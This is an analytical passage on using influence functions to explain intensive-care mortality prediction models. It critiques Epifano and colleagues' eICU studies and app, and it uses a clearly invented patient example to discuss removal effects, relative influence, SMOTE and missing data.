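The local score for lactate adds up the effects of slightly raising each past patient's lactate. It is therefore the rate at which the index patient's loss would change if every past patient's lactate had been slightly higher and the index patient's own lactate had stayed the same.

For a logistic regression with an intercept and no penalty, the answer follows without any Hessian. If every past lactate were 0.1 higher, refitting would leave the lactate parameter unchanged and lower the intercept by 0.1 times that parameter. All the training patients would keep their predicted risks. The index patient's log-odds would fall by the same amount as the intercept, which gives

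local score = (y − p) × parameter

where p is the index patient's predicted risk and y is the outcome assumed for that patient. The factor y − p is the same for every measurement, so the measurements have the same order of importance for every index patient.

The table compares these scores with SHAP in the invented model from the first section. The two index patients are the 74-year-old man on a ventilator with a lactate of 6.0 and a 30-year-old breathing unaided with a lactate of 1.0. The influence scores use death as the assumed outcome for both patients. They also use standardized measurements, with standard deviations of 2 mmol/L for lactate, 16 years for age and 0.46 for ventilator use.

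| Measurement | SHAP, man of 74 | Influence score, man of 74 | SHAP, patient of 30 | Influence score, patient of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +1.40 | +0.36 | −0.35 | +0.69 |
| Age | +0.40 | +0.33 | −1.36 | +0.63 |
| Ventilator | +0.63 | +0.21 | −0.27 | +0.41 |

SHAP attributes the younger patient's low risk mostly to age. Lactate ranks first by influence score for both patients, and the score for a normal lactate of 1.0 is nearly twice the score for a lactate of 6.0. In the app, Epifano and colleagues tell users that a score's sign shows which outcome the measurement contributed towards and its size shows how much. A doctor who read the scores that way would conclude that a normal lactate contributed towards a prediction of death for a healthy 30-year-old.

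A similar argument applies to a neural network, where the constants in the first layer can absorb the shift. If the network was trained to a strict minimum without a penalty, and the calculation includes every layer, the local score equals the negative gradient of the index patient's loss with respect to that patient's own measurement. Software can calculate this gradient quickly without the Hessian or any training records. Unlike the scores in a logistic regression, the gradient can rank the measurements differently for different patients, but it still describes the effect of a small further change, not the contribution of the current value.

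The group's networks did not meet these conditions exactly. The 2020 calculation used only the output layer, and training of the app's ordinary network included a penalty and stopped after 127 steps. The influence scores may therefore differ from the plain gradient, but neither paper compares the two, so it is unclear what the influence calculation adds.

In a well-fitted model, the global scores should all be close to zero, which is a more basic problem. At the fitted minimum, the gradient of the average training loss is zero, apart from the effect of any penalty. A test set from the same hospitals should have nearly the same gradient, and the formula for the global score multiplies everything else by this test gradient. The order of the scores would therefore mostly reflect small differences between the training and test data.

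The 2020 study tested the scores on artificial data with two groups of points that differed in one feature and had the same average in the other. The global scores correlated above 0.95 with the parameters of a logistic regression. The scores for single points at the centres of the two groups differed from the parameters and from each other. In an unpenalized logistic regression, both the global and single-point scores should be exact multiples of the parameters, so a penalty, unfinished training or noise from LiSSA may explain the difference. With only two features, any two lists of scores correlate at 1 or −1. The reported correlation must therefore combine results from several runs or outputs, but the researchers do not explain how.

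### The 2020 results on eICU

The main dataset had 148,532 patients and 20 measurements from the first day in intensive care. A subset of 19,379 patients with sepsis had 28 measurements. About 95% of patients survived in the full dataset and 90% in the subset. The group dropped measurements that were missing for more than half of the patients or that correlated above 0.9 with another measurement, and filled in the remaining missing values statistically. It then compared five models by fivefold cross-validation, which tests each model on each fifth of the data after fitting it to the other four.

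It fitted each model with and without SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of patients who died. Each example is a point between real patients who died and had similar measurements. The table gives the AUROC for each version.

| Model | Sepsis, without SMOTE | Sepsis, with SMOTE | All patients, without SMOTE | All patients, with SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPS | 0.772 | 0.774 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
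| APACHE IVa | 0.785 | 0.786 | 0.845 | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression | 0.799 | 0.800 | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| XGBoost | 0.690 | 0.720 | 0.689 | 0.812 |
| Neural network | 0.797 | 0.805 | 0.833 | 0.856 |

Logistic regression was the best model without SMOTE. The neural network outperformed every other model only when SMOTE was used, and it then beat logistic regression by less than 0.01 in both datasets. The group nevertheless concludes that the neural network was best overall. The comparison matters because influence estimates are much more reliable for logistic regression. XGBoost did surprisingly poorly. Zhu and colleagues reached 0.855 with it on a small sample of eICU, so the 2020 version may have been badly tuned or scored.

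SMOTE would also complicate any explanation based on past patients. If 5% of the patients in a dataset died, balancing it with SMOTE makes about 95% of the deaths in the training data artificial. A list of influential patients who died would therefore consist mostly of artificial patients. Removing a real patient who died would also require removing the artificial patients derived from that person.

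The clearest advantage of influence functions was speed. Calculating the global scores for the sepsis network took about 1.5 minutes, compared with about 220 minutes for SHAP. On the full dataset, SHAP took more than a week on a GPU. But the two methods did different amounts of computation, because the influence calculation solves one set of equations for the average test loss, while SHAP explains each patient separately before averaging. If SHAP scored each of the roughly 3,900 patients in one sepsis test set, it took about 3.4 seconds per patient, which is fast enough for bedside use.

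### Agreement with clinicians' choices

The group also asked intensive care clinicians to choose the ten measurements that best indicate mortality; 50 answered for sepsis and 20 for all patients. It then counted how many of the clinicians' ten most popular choices appeared in each method's top ten. Influence functions shared four measurements with the clinicians for sepsis and two for all patients, the same as SHAP on the same network. SHAP on XGBoost shared five and three. These counts do not support the abstract's claim that influence functions came closer to the experts' choices than other traditional methods did.

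The published counts also mix models fitted with and without SMOTE. Recounting from the group's full lists gives:

| Method | Sepsis, without SMOTE | Sepsis, with SMOTE | All patients, without SMOTE | All patients, with SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression parameters | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| SHAP on XGBoost | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| SHAP on the neural network | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Influence functions on the neural network | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

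None of these numbers is impressive. Together, the lists for all patients include 19 of the 20 inputs, but only four of those 19 (age, lactate, creatinine and platelets) were among the clinicians' choices. Most of the clinicians' other choices, such as leukaemia and AIDS, cannot have been inputs. Ten inputs picked at random would share two or slightly more with the clinicians' choices on average, which is no worse than influence functions did. For sepsis, random picks would share between 2.5 and 3.6 on average, depending on how many of the clinicians' choices were inputs.

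Agreement with clinicians is a poor test of an explanation, because a correct explanation should reveal when a model relies on something irrelevant. The group included a patient identifier as a control. SHAP ranked it sixth for the sepsis network without SMOTE and ninth for XGBoost with SMOTE, while influence functions never ranked it in the top ten. The group counts this in favour of influence functions, but the models may have used the identifier. If the numbers run in blocks by hospital, for example, they carry information about where a patient was treated. The group could have settled this by shuffling the identifiers and checking whether the predictions changed, but it reports no such test.

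### The app from 2021 to 2023

For the app, the group trained two networks on data from nearly 200,000 patients in eICU and MIMIC-III. A statistical screen reduced the measurements to 20, and clinicians cut these to 12, partly because they could not act on some of the highest-ranked ones. The final inputs were lactate, mechanical ventilation, the eye, verbal and motor scores of the Glasgow Coma Scale, albumin, age, creatinine, clotting time, white cell count, blood urea nitrogen and mean arterial pressure.

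One network was ordinary and the other was Bayesian, meaning that each parameter has a mean and a variance instead of a single value. The Bayesian network carries both through its layers, so each prediction also has a variance. The app turns this variance into a confidence score between 0 and 1, the share of training patients whose predictions had a higher variance. It also shows the predicted risk, a bar chart of the 12 influence scores and, in a drop-down menu, summary statistics for the training patients, but it doesn't show individual past patients.

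In cross-validation on eICU, the ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.89 and the Bayesian one 0.88. The group's comparison table lists 0.84 for APACHE IV and 0.90 for an earlier elastic-net model with 20 inputs, a form of penalized regression that is simpler than either network.

The displayed risk is also unreliable as a probability. Training the ordinary network with a weight of 14.8 on each death inflates the predicted odds of death by about the same factor. An output of 50% corresponds to a true risk of about 6%, and a true risk of 49% would be displayed as 93%. The group expected the models to be well calibrated because the training set was large, but describes no correction for the weighting. In cross-validation on the combined data, only 19% of the patients whom either network classified as likely to die actually died.

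### Accuracy against clinicians

Clinicians entered 59 patients between January and November 2021 and 25 between January and May 2023. The group recorded outcomes for 21 of the 2021 patients and 22 of the 2023 patients. About 80% of the 2021 patients with recorded outcomes died, compared with 36% of those from 2023 and 8% of patients in the training data. COVID-19 probably explains part of the difference, but clinicians also chose which patients to enter, and most of the 2021 patients have no recorded outcome.

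The group defines accuracy as the share of patients whose outcome was predicted correctly. The clinicians and the Bayesian network both reached 0.95 in 2021 and 0.83 in 2023, while the ordinary network reached 0.90 and 0.75. The 2023 figures cannot come from 22 patients, because 18 or 19 correct predictions would give 0.82 or 0.86, not 0.83, and 16 or 17 would give 0.73 or 0.77, not 0.75. They would match 10 and 9 correct predictions out of 12, or 20 and 18 out of 24. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals for both sample sizes.

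| Forecaster | Accuracy in 2021 (21 patients) | 95% interval | Accuracy in 2023 | 95% interval if 12 patients | 95% interval if 24 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.95 | 77% to 99% | 0.83 | 55% to 95% | 64% to 93% |
| Bayesian network | 0.95 | 77% to 99% | 0.83 | 55% to 95% | 64% to 93% |
| Ordinary network | 0.90 | 71% to 97% | 0.75 | 47% to 91% | 55% to 88% |

Predicting death for every patient in 2021 would have been right about 80% of the time, a rate within all three intervals for that year. Both networks' AUROC of 0.99 in 2021 depends on only about four survivors.

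Epifano and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian network matched the clinicians and the ordinary network did worse. The gap between the networks is one patient in 2021 and one or two in 2023. Even if the networks disagreed about no other patients, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.5 for a difference of two patients and 0.25 for three. The data are compatible with either network being better, and with both being noticeably worse than the clinicians.

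One of the statistical tests also looks wrong. The group reports that the death rate in 2023 did not differ significantly from the 8% in the training data, but if the true rate were 8%, the chance of eight or more deaths among 22 patients would be about 1 in 5,000.

The group considers the study's main limitation to be the lack of integration with hospital records, which meant doctors had to stop work and type 12 values into a phone during a pandemic. The group estimates that automatic data entry could have allowed the study to include ten times as many patients. It doubts that this would have changed the findings, but the intervals are so wide that it easily could have.

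### How the group checked the explanations

To check the influence scores, the group drew 500 pairs of patients from the app's data. For each measurement, it correlated the difference between the two patients' values with the difference between their scores. Most correlations were moderate to high in both networks, which the group took as evidence that the explanations worked.

The group attributes this procedure to Koh and Liang, who validated influence functions by removing training examples and retraining the model. But the app study did not remove any patients or refit any models. The group had warned in its study of fragility that explanations without proper validation could mislead users.

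The correlations are weak evidence because even an uninformative score can produce them. In the logistic regression example, if every patient has the same assumed outcome, the difference between two patients' scores for any measurement is proportional to the difference in their predicted risks. Lactate passes the check because patients with a higher lactate usually have a higher predicted risk, and any other measurement that rises or falls with risk passes for the same reason. An app could also pass if it displayed the predicted risk as the score for all 12 measurements.

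The group also reports only the absolute size of each correlation, so a score that moved in the wrong direction would look as good as one that moved in the right direction. The 500 pairs come from at most 84 patients, so each patient appears in many pairs. Treating the pairs as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

The developers could have tested the scores directly by raising one measurement slightly for every training patient, refitting the ordinary network from the same starting parameters and comparing the change in the index patient's loss with the score. This would have taken one refit per measurement, or only about 12 minutes at the speed assumed earlier. The test would show whether the scores are correct, but not whether they are useful to a doctor.

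The scores are calculated from the index patient's loss, which depends on the patient's outcome, but Epifano and colleagues do not state which outcome they assumed for living patients. For the ordinary network, this choice affects the signs of the scores but not the order of the measurements. The Bayesian network's training loss also depends on the predicted variance, so if the group used that loss, the assumed outcome could change the order as well. Without knowing the assumed outcome, a doctor cannot tell whether a positive bar for lactate means that lactate raised or lowered the risk.

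### Did the explanations vary for the right reasons?

Epifano and colleagues compared the three highest-scoring measurements for each patient. Nine of the 12 measurements ranked in the top three for at least one patient with the Bayesian network, compared with six with the ordinary network. The ordinary network also tended to give a measurement's score the same sign for nearly all patients, while the signs varied more with the Bayesian network. They suggest that the Bayesian explanations may better reflect each patient's characteristics.

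The ordinary network's results are consistent with it behaving much like a logistic regression, where the order never changes. The greater variety in the Bayesian network could reflect real differences between patients or noise in the calculation. Retraining the Bayesian network with a different random seed would help to separate the two. If the same patient received a different top three each time, the variety would be weak evidence of real differences between patients. The group does not report retraining the network in this way.

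The paper also notes that lactate and albumin were among the Bayesian network's top measurements in both periods. It argues that they should be important because their values in 2021 differed significantly from those in the training data. But neither network was retrained after the app's launch, so a change in the patients could not have made the model depend more on lactate in general. The shift was also absent in 2023, when both measurements still ranked highly.

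The study also cannot show whether the explanations helped anyone. Clinicians recorded their forecasts before they saw the model's prediction, which makes the comparison of accuracy fair, but they did not record a second forecast afterwards. Showing the predicted risk first and the bar chart later, with a new forecast after each, would have separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Epifano's doctoral dissertation, *Better Models for High-Stakes Tasks* (2023), nevertheless describes the deployment as showing "significant utility beyond traditional methods". The abstract also calls the scores "instance-level explanations", although his professional web page, *Career Profile*, more accurately says the software computes feature attribution.

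### Later models

Searches of PubMed and preprint servers found no later mortality or deterioration model that shows clinicians the training patients who most influenced a prediction. Developers have mostly used SHAP instead. *E-CatBoost* (2022), which predicts mortality from eICU data, uses SHAP and LIME to explain the highest-risk patient in each disease category. The 2026 models by Karim and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues also use SHAP. In its review of earlier work, *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a field that has converged on SHAP.

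Newer explanations can be much more detailed but still list only measurements. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026) gives the example of a patient with a predicted risk of 95% who later died. The display highlights a fall in mean arterial pressure from 75 to 52 mmHg over the last hours, poor oxygenation on the ventilator and treatment with norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. A doctor can check these details against the patient's chart, but cannot see which past patients' data led the model to link such a fall to a higher risk of death.

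Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, come slightly closer to using past patients. They trained a neural network on 284,302 hospital admissions to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, then showed clinicians three kinds of explanation. The first gives scores for measurements, and the second gives rules that are sufficient for the prediction. The third shows how the patient's measurements would have to differ for the predicted risk to fall below a threshold, taking the replacement values from a random sample of 100 training patients. Some of the curves shown are therefore real past patients' heart rates or blood pressures. But the software chooses them because they lower the predicted risk, regardless of how much those patients influenced the model, and the display does not present them as cases.

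*Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) describes a hypothetical survival model that would compare a new patient with two past patients, one who died early and one who survived for a moderate time. The model would choose these prototypes by similarity, not influence, and the paper recommends using real patients so that doctors can look at their records.

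The method's reputation may also have discouraged developers. Sierra-Botero and colleagues, in their guide to explanation methods for healthcare, call influence functions computationally prohibitive for large datasets and cite research that found them unsuitable for neural networks. The computational objection does not apply to a logistic regression with a dozen measurements.

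## Reading the list of influential patients for one prediction

No published mortality model shows doctors its most influential training patients, so the case in this section is invented. The index patient is the 74-year-old man on a ventilator with a lactate of 6.0, who has pneumonia with septic shock. The logistic regression from the first section gives him a 49% risk of dying in hospital, compared with 8% for the average patient. Its developers have now fitted it to 200,000 patients instead of 500. His doctor opens a list of five of the most influential training patients, all of whom were on a ventilator.

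| Training patient | Age | Lactate | Diagnosis and course | Hospital, year | Model's risk for this patient | Outcome | Removal effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 81 | 15.0 | Perforated bowel | 41, 2014 | 97% | survived | +0.0144 |
| E | 45 | 13.0 | Prolonged seizure | 41, 2014 | 78% | survived | +0.0087 |
| F | 66 | 10.0 | Pneumonia and asthma, straight to intensive care | 7, 2015 | 74% | survived | +0.0073 |
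| G | 72 | 7.0 | Pneumonia with septic shock | 1, 2003 | 56% | died | −0.0034 |
| H | 38 | 10.5 | Cardiac arrest, treatment withdrawn on day 2 | 41, 2015 | 52% | died | −0.0042 |

A positive removal effect means the man's risk would rise without that patient. The software ranks positive and negative effects separately because a single ranking by size would put survivors like D at the top. The model predicts that most patients with a very high lactate will die, so the survivors among them have larger losses.

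### Checking the records

The doctor can start with the outcomes. D left hospital alive despite a predicted risk of 97%. In a model of death in hospital, a patient who moves to a hospice or another hospital and dies there the next day counts as a survivor. The lactate could also be wrong. If someone typed 15.0 instead of 1.5, D's predicted risk should have been 21%, and D's survival would not be surprising. The next section covers how to search the whole dataset for such errors.

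E's record may be correct and still be a poor guide to this man. Violent muscle activity during a seizure raises lactate, which usually falls again soon after the seizure stops, whereas a high lactate in septic shock is a sign of failing circulation. The model has no input for diagnosis, so E's survival weakens the link between lactate and death for all patients. In 2020, Epifano and colleagues analysed patients with sepsis separately because they assumed that the measurements that predict death may depend on the diagnosis. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) compares models fitted within one diagnostic group of eICU patients with a method that also uses data from the other groups. A model fitted only to patients with septic shock would exclude E, but with fewer patients, each would have more influence.

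Hospital 41 treated three of the five patients, although it supplied only 2% of the training data. If there were 50 hospitals of that size, the chance that at least three of five randomly chosen patients came from the same hospital would be about 1 in 250. Hospital 41 may transfer dying patients elsewhere, or measure lactate in patients whom other hospitals would not test. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018) gives such differences in care and record-keeping as the reason to expect a model trained at one hospital to perform considerably worse at others. G raises a different doubt, because treatment for septic shock has changed since 2003.

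### When treatment changes the outcome

H died after doctors withdrew treatment, and F survived after going straight to intensive care. The model was fitted as if both outcomes depended only on age, lactate and ventilation. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the best-known example of this problem. In the mid-1990s, a research project in the United States trained models to predict death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. One method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

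The pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma usually went directly to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk below average. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied these patients the treatment that kept their risk low.

On one dataset, the project's neural networks were much more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.86 versus 0.77. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem but could not tell what other similar patterns the networks had learned. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see its asthma parameter and change it.

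Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible but still readable model to 9,847 patients from the same project. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients in the last two groups also received earlier or more aggressive care.

A list of influential patients might have exposed the asthma pattern, but only to a doctor who knew how hospitals treated asthma. For a new patient with asthma, the list would probably include past patients with asthma who survived pneumonia. Their recorded outcomes would be correct, and their illness would match the new patient's. The model's 46 inputs cover medical history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but not the treatment that followed, so a display limited to those inputs would omit the treatment that explains the pattern.

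Caruana and colleagues mention deleting these patients as one of the possible repairs. But if the developers removed every patient with asthma, the model would have no data for estimating the effect of asthma.

Whether the pattern is a fault depends on how a hospital uses the model. In a talk, Caruana (2022) said the unrepaired pneumonia model was good for health insurers, who need to predict outcomes under current care, but needed repair before anyone used it for treatment decisions. The man with the lactate of 6.0 is already in intensive care, so F's rapid admission is less of a concern for him than it would be for a patient in the emergency department.

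### How much one patient counts

The removal effects in the table are tiny. To calculate them, suppose that the values of p(1 − p) for the 200,000 training patients add up to 14,000. Suppose also that, with each patient weighted by p(1 − p), the average age is 68 (standard deviation 14), the average lactate is 3.0 (standard deviation 2.5), 45% are on a ventilator (standard deviation 0.5), and the three measurements are uncorrelated. For an index patient on a ventilator and a training patient on a ventilator, the influence formula then becomes

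change in log-odds ≈ (p − y) / 14,000 × [1 + a₀a/14² + l₀l/2.5² + 0.55²/0.5²]

where a and l are the training patient's differences from the average age and lactate, and a₀ and l₀ are the index patient's. For D, the bracket is 1 + 0.40 + 5.76 + 1.21 = 8.37, and p − y is 0.967. The change in log-odds is 0.00058, which moves the man's risk from 49% to 49.0144%.

Removing all five patients would raise his risk by an estimated 0.023 points, far too little to see on a display that rounds to whole percentages. The standard error of his predicted risk is about 0.4 points, nearly 30 times D's effect, so a new random sample of 200,000 patients from the same hospitals would usually change the prediction far more than removing D would.

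These figures agree with the earlier example, in which the developers fitted the model to 500 people and removing patient A lowered the risk by 1.1 points. With 400 times as many patients, that effect would shrink to about 0.003 points, close to G's. Tong and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the largest effect any one training example can have on an unrelated new case shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

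The doctor also cannot treat the effects as shares of the 49%, because unlike SHAP scores, they don't divide up a total. In a logistic regression without a penalty, the 200,000 patients' estimated effects on the log-odds add up to zero because their gradients do.

### The influence of a group

The doctor's doubt about E applies to every patient whose lactate rose because of a seizure. Suppose the training data include 300 such patients who survived, each with the same effect on the man's prediction as E. Removing them all would raise his log-odds by an estimated 0.105, and his risk from 49% to 51.6%. That change is large enough to notice, and estimating it addresses a clearer medical question than examining E's record alone.

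The estimated effect of a group is the sum of its members' estimated individual effects. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this approach on logistic regressions and similar models for five datasets, including one of 20,000 records for predicting hospital readmission. For each dataset they formed 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. These included groups of examples that shared a feature value and groups of examples with a large influence on the same test case. The estimated and actual effects had rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but the estimates were usually too small, sometimes by a wide margin.

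A hospital can therefore use these sums to choose which groups to examine, then refit the model without those groups to measure the effect. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial cases in which the usual pattern fails, so the ranking can be wrong too.

Group influence would also let the doctor investigate her suspicion about hospital 41. The number of patients a hospital supplied may be a poor guide to its influence. In one language task, Koh and colleagues grouped the training examples by the paid worker who had written them, and found no correlation between workers' influence and the number of examples they had written. In another, where they grouped examples by the automatic rule that had labelled them, larger groups did have more influence.

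### The smallest set that would change the decision

A doctor who acts on a risk threshold may care more about whether a prediction crosses it than about a shift of two points. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would reverse a yes-or-no prediction. Their basic method estimates how removing each example would change the predicted probability, ranks the examples by that effect, and adds the effects from the top until the total is enough to cross the threshold. This works because a set's estimated effect is the sum of its members' effects, so, as Rubinstein and Hopkins point out, the set of a given size with the largest estimated effect is the top of the ranking.

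A second version removes the candidate set, updates the parameters with one approximate step, recalculates the influences and searches the candidate set for a smaller one. With film reviews represented by word counts, this reduced the average set from 247 to 151 of the 6,920 training reviews.

The method found a set for 78% of the test reviews, and refitting the model without the set reversed the prediction for essentially all of them. With essay grades, where only 10% of the essays were in the top class, it found a set for 12%. Success also depended on how the model represented the text. For short social media posts represented by a neural network's output, the method found a set for 90% of the test posts, but refitting reversed the prediction for only 68%. A hospital should therefore refit the model without a set of patients before telling a doctor that removing them would change the decision.

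Suppose the hospital requires a senior review for every patient with a predicted risk of 45% or more. The man's log-odds would have to fall by 0.16 to bring his risk below 45%. At G's rate, that would mean removing about 1,200 patients who died, or 0.6% of the training data. No doctor could read that many records, but the number may still be useful. For a similar man with a predicted risk of 45.1%, removing about 30 patients would be enough.

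This difference comes mostly from the distance to the threshold, which the doctor can see without any influence calculation. Yang and colleagues found that the size of the set correlates with the predicted probability but adds information to it, because some confident predictions depended on only a few training examples. This should be rarer in a model with four parameters trained on 200,000 patients.

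One proposed way to contest a prediction is to identify a set of training examples whose removal would reverse it. In one example, a model judged a favourable film review to be negative, and removing a single training review would have reversed this. The two reviews shared little beyond a few words, such as "sex" and "drugs", so the person who wrote the favourable review could reasonably have objected to the prediction.

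If the software finds a set of patients whose removal reverses a mortality model's decision, that is not evidence that anything is wrong with their data, because it selected them for that effect. Someone who looks for faults only among patients who raised the predicted risk will find some and remove them, but leave similar faults among patients who lowered it. A fairer test sets a rule on medical grounds first, such as excluding everyone whose lactate was measured after a seizure, and applies it both to patients who survived and to those who died. Yang and colleagues add that several different sets may reverse the same prediction, and that the set may depend on the random seed if training is random.

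A related method changes outcomes instead of removing patients. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) found smaller sets this way than with the other methods it compared. In a logistic regression, removing a patient eliminates a pull proportional to the gap between predicted risk and outcome, while switching the outcome changes that signed gap by 1. For G, the gap is 0.44, so changing the outcomes of about 530 patients like G would have the same effect as removing 1,200. This calculation is more relevant when the doctor suspects that the outcomes are wrong. If D actually died, correcting the record would raise the man's risk by 0.0149 points, hardly more than removing D would.

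### Why the same patients keep appearing

D would also rank highly for many other index patients. For example, removing D would change the log-odds of a 60-year-old woman on a ventilator with a lactate of 4.5 twice as much as removing a patient who had exactly her measurements and died. Like patient B in the first section, D combines a high loss with an extreme lactate. Removing D therefore moves the parameters further than removing almost anyone else, which affects every prediction that depends on those parameters.

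In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured this repetition in a model that recognises handwritten digits. Across 10,000 test images, only 2,704 different training images appeared as the most influential supporting example. On average, the model had given these training images a probability of just 17% for their correct digit. A user is unlikely to be convinced when the same odd example is given as the explanation for many unrelated predictions.

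Their remedy, relative influence, divides an example's influence on the index case by a measure of its effect on the whole model. One version is

relative influence = influence of z on the index patient / √(influence of z on itself)

With this version, 8,776 different training images appeared, and the average probability rose to 94%. In another test, a network classified surnames by language. For the Russian name Vasyukov, ordinary influence selected Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, while relative influence selected names ending in "kov", such as Gasyukov.

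Relative influence is simpler for a logistic regression that predicts mortality. The gap between predicted risk and outcome appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels except for its sign. The score then measures only how closely the direction of the training patient's measurements matches that of the index patient's, after adjustment by the Hessian. In the table below, a score of 1 or −1 means the directions are exactly the same.

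| Training patient | Removal effect (percentage points) | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|
| D | +0.0144 | +0.84 |
| E | +0.0087 | +0.70 |
| F | +0.0073 | +0.89 |
| G | −0.0034 | −0.99 |
| H | −0.0042 | −0.63 |

G, whose age, lactate and diagnosis are closest to the man's, moves from last place to first. The doctor may find this list easier to understand, but it is now close to a list of similar patients. It also doesn't show how surprising each outcome was. A patient who survived despite a predicted risk of 97% scores no higher than one with the same measurements for whom the model had predicted survival.

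The patients selected by relative influence also have less effect on the prediction than those selected by ordinary influence. For each of 100 test images, Barshan and colleagues removed the top training image and refitted the model. The test loss changed by an average of 0.0106 when the image was chosen by ordinary influence, 0.0086 when it was chosen by this version of relative influence, and 0.0048 when it was the nearest neighbour. The denominator must also be computed for every training example, which is trivial for a small logistic regression but needs further approximations in a large network. Relative influence also moves down the list unusual patients like D, whose records most need checking. A display could show both rankings, as long as it shows the actual effect of removing each patient.

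### Weighted deaths

The list also depends on how the developers prepared the data. Epifano and colleagues gave deaths a weight of 14.8 in one network, so removing one patient who died counts as removing 14.8 identical patients. But the weighting also raises the predicted risk of death, which narrows the gap between prediction and outcome for these patients. A patient's pull is this gap multiplied by the weight. The table shows the net effect in a logistic regression where the weighting only multiplies all the odds by 14.8.

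| Training patient | Risk without weighting | Pull without weighting | Pull with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died unexpectedly | 2% | 0.98 | 11.4 |
| G, died | 56% | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| D, survived | 97% | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The unexpected death and D's unexpected survival pull on the parameters about equally without weighting, but the death pulls 11 times as hard once weighting is applied. Weighting also changes the Hessian, so the removal effects will not follow these numbers exactly, but unexpected deaths will tend to move towards the top of the list. Although the list still describes the weighted model correctly, a doctor who does not know about the weighting could conclude that these deaths were medically more informative than the survivals.

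For the group's other network, which left out many survivors at random, another random choice would make different survivors eligible for the list.

### Artificial patients

SMOTE, which Epifano and colleagues used in 2020, can put patients on the list who never existed. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, give its rule as

new record = record i + λ (record j − record i)

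where i is a real patient from the rarer class, j is usually one of the five most similar patients in that class, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the software combined G and H with λ = 0.5, it would create a 55-year-old with a lactate of 8.75 who died. (Real pairs would usually be more alike.) If only one of the two had been on a ventilator, the new patient would be half on a ventilator, unless the developers used the variant of SMOTE for mixed data.

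The doctor cannot check this patient's outcome, treatment or hospital, because the patient is artificial and has none. She also cannot simply attribute the patient's influence to G and H. When 5% of patients die and SMOTE balances the classes, the software creates 18 artificial patients for every real death. Each real patient who died then contributes to about 36 artificial ones on average, 18 as the starting record and 18 as the partner.

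Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of studies using SMOTE apply it before separating the test data, so some of the artificial training patients it creates may be partly copied from test patients. If a hospital tried out its list on those test patients, the most influential "past patients" could be near-copies of the index patient.

Balancing the classes also appears to bring little benefit. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without balancing on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, including one for death in intensive care within 48 hours. SMOTE lowered the AUROC by about 0.01, and balancing generally made the predicted risks less accurate. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that balancing made logistic regression strongly overestimate the risk of the rarer outcome, especially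 when that outcome was very rare. Developers who want to catch more deaths can lower the decision threshold instead. The training set then contains only real patients, each counted once, which also makes the list easier to interpret.

### Values that nobody measured

Even a real patient's record may contain values that nobody measured. Under Epifano and colleagues' rule for missing data, up to half of the lactate values in the training data could be estimates. If F's lactate of 10.0 were an estimate, F's survival would be weak evidence about high lactate, because F's real lactate might have been normal.

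The influence formula treats estimated values as if they were real and fixed. It does not account for how removing a patient would also slightly change the values estimated for other patients.

Some datasets replace missing values with a code. In the pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues used, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. They found no heart rates between 40 and 120 and concluded that the people who prepared the data had coded heart rates in this normal range as 0. A doctor who saw a survivor with a heart rate of 0 on the list would reasonably suspect an error, but the 0 meant that the patient's heart rate was normal.

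A missing test result can also be informative. The same model gave a lower risk to patients without a blood urea nitrogen result, probably because doctors rarely order the test for people who look well. A display should therefore mark every estimated or coded value and, where possible, show the original record.

### Conclusions that the list cannot support

A removal effect describes how the model would change if its developers deleted a record, not a cause of anything in the index patient's body. D's survival in 2014 and G's death had no effect on the man's own risk. Caruana and colleagues similarly write that their model for hospital readmission "is not causal". It had linked high doses of certain drugs to readmission, and they leave it to medical experts to work out why.

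For the same reason, the list is not a guide to treatment. F went straight to intensive care and survived, but the software chose F for F's effect on the model's parameters, and the list includes no comparable patients who received different care. Inferring treatment from the model can be dangerous, as in the asthma example. Caruana explained in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that patients with asthma have a lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. A doctor who treated them less because of their low predicted risk would make the prediction false.

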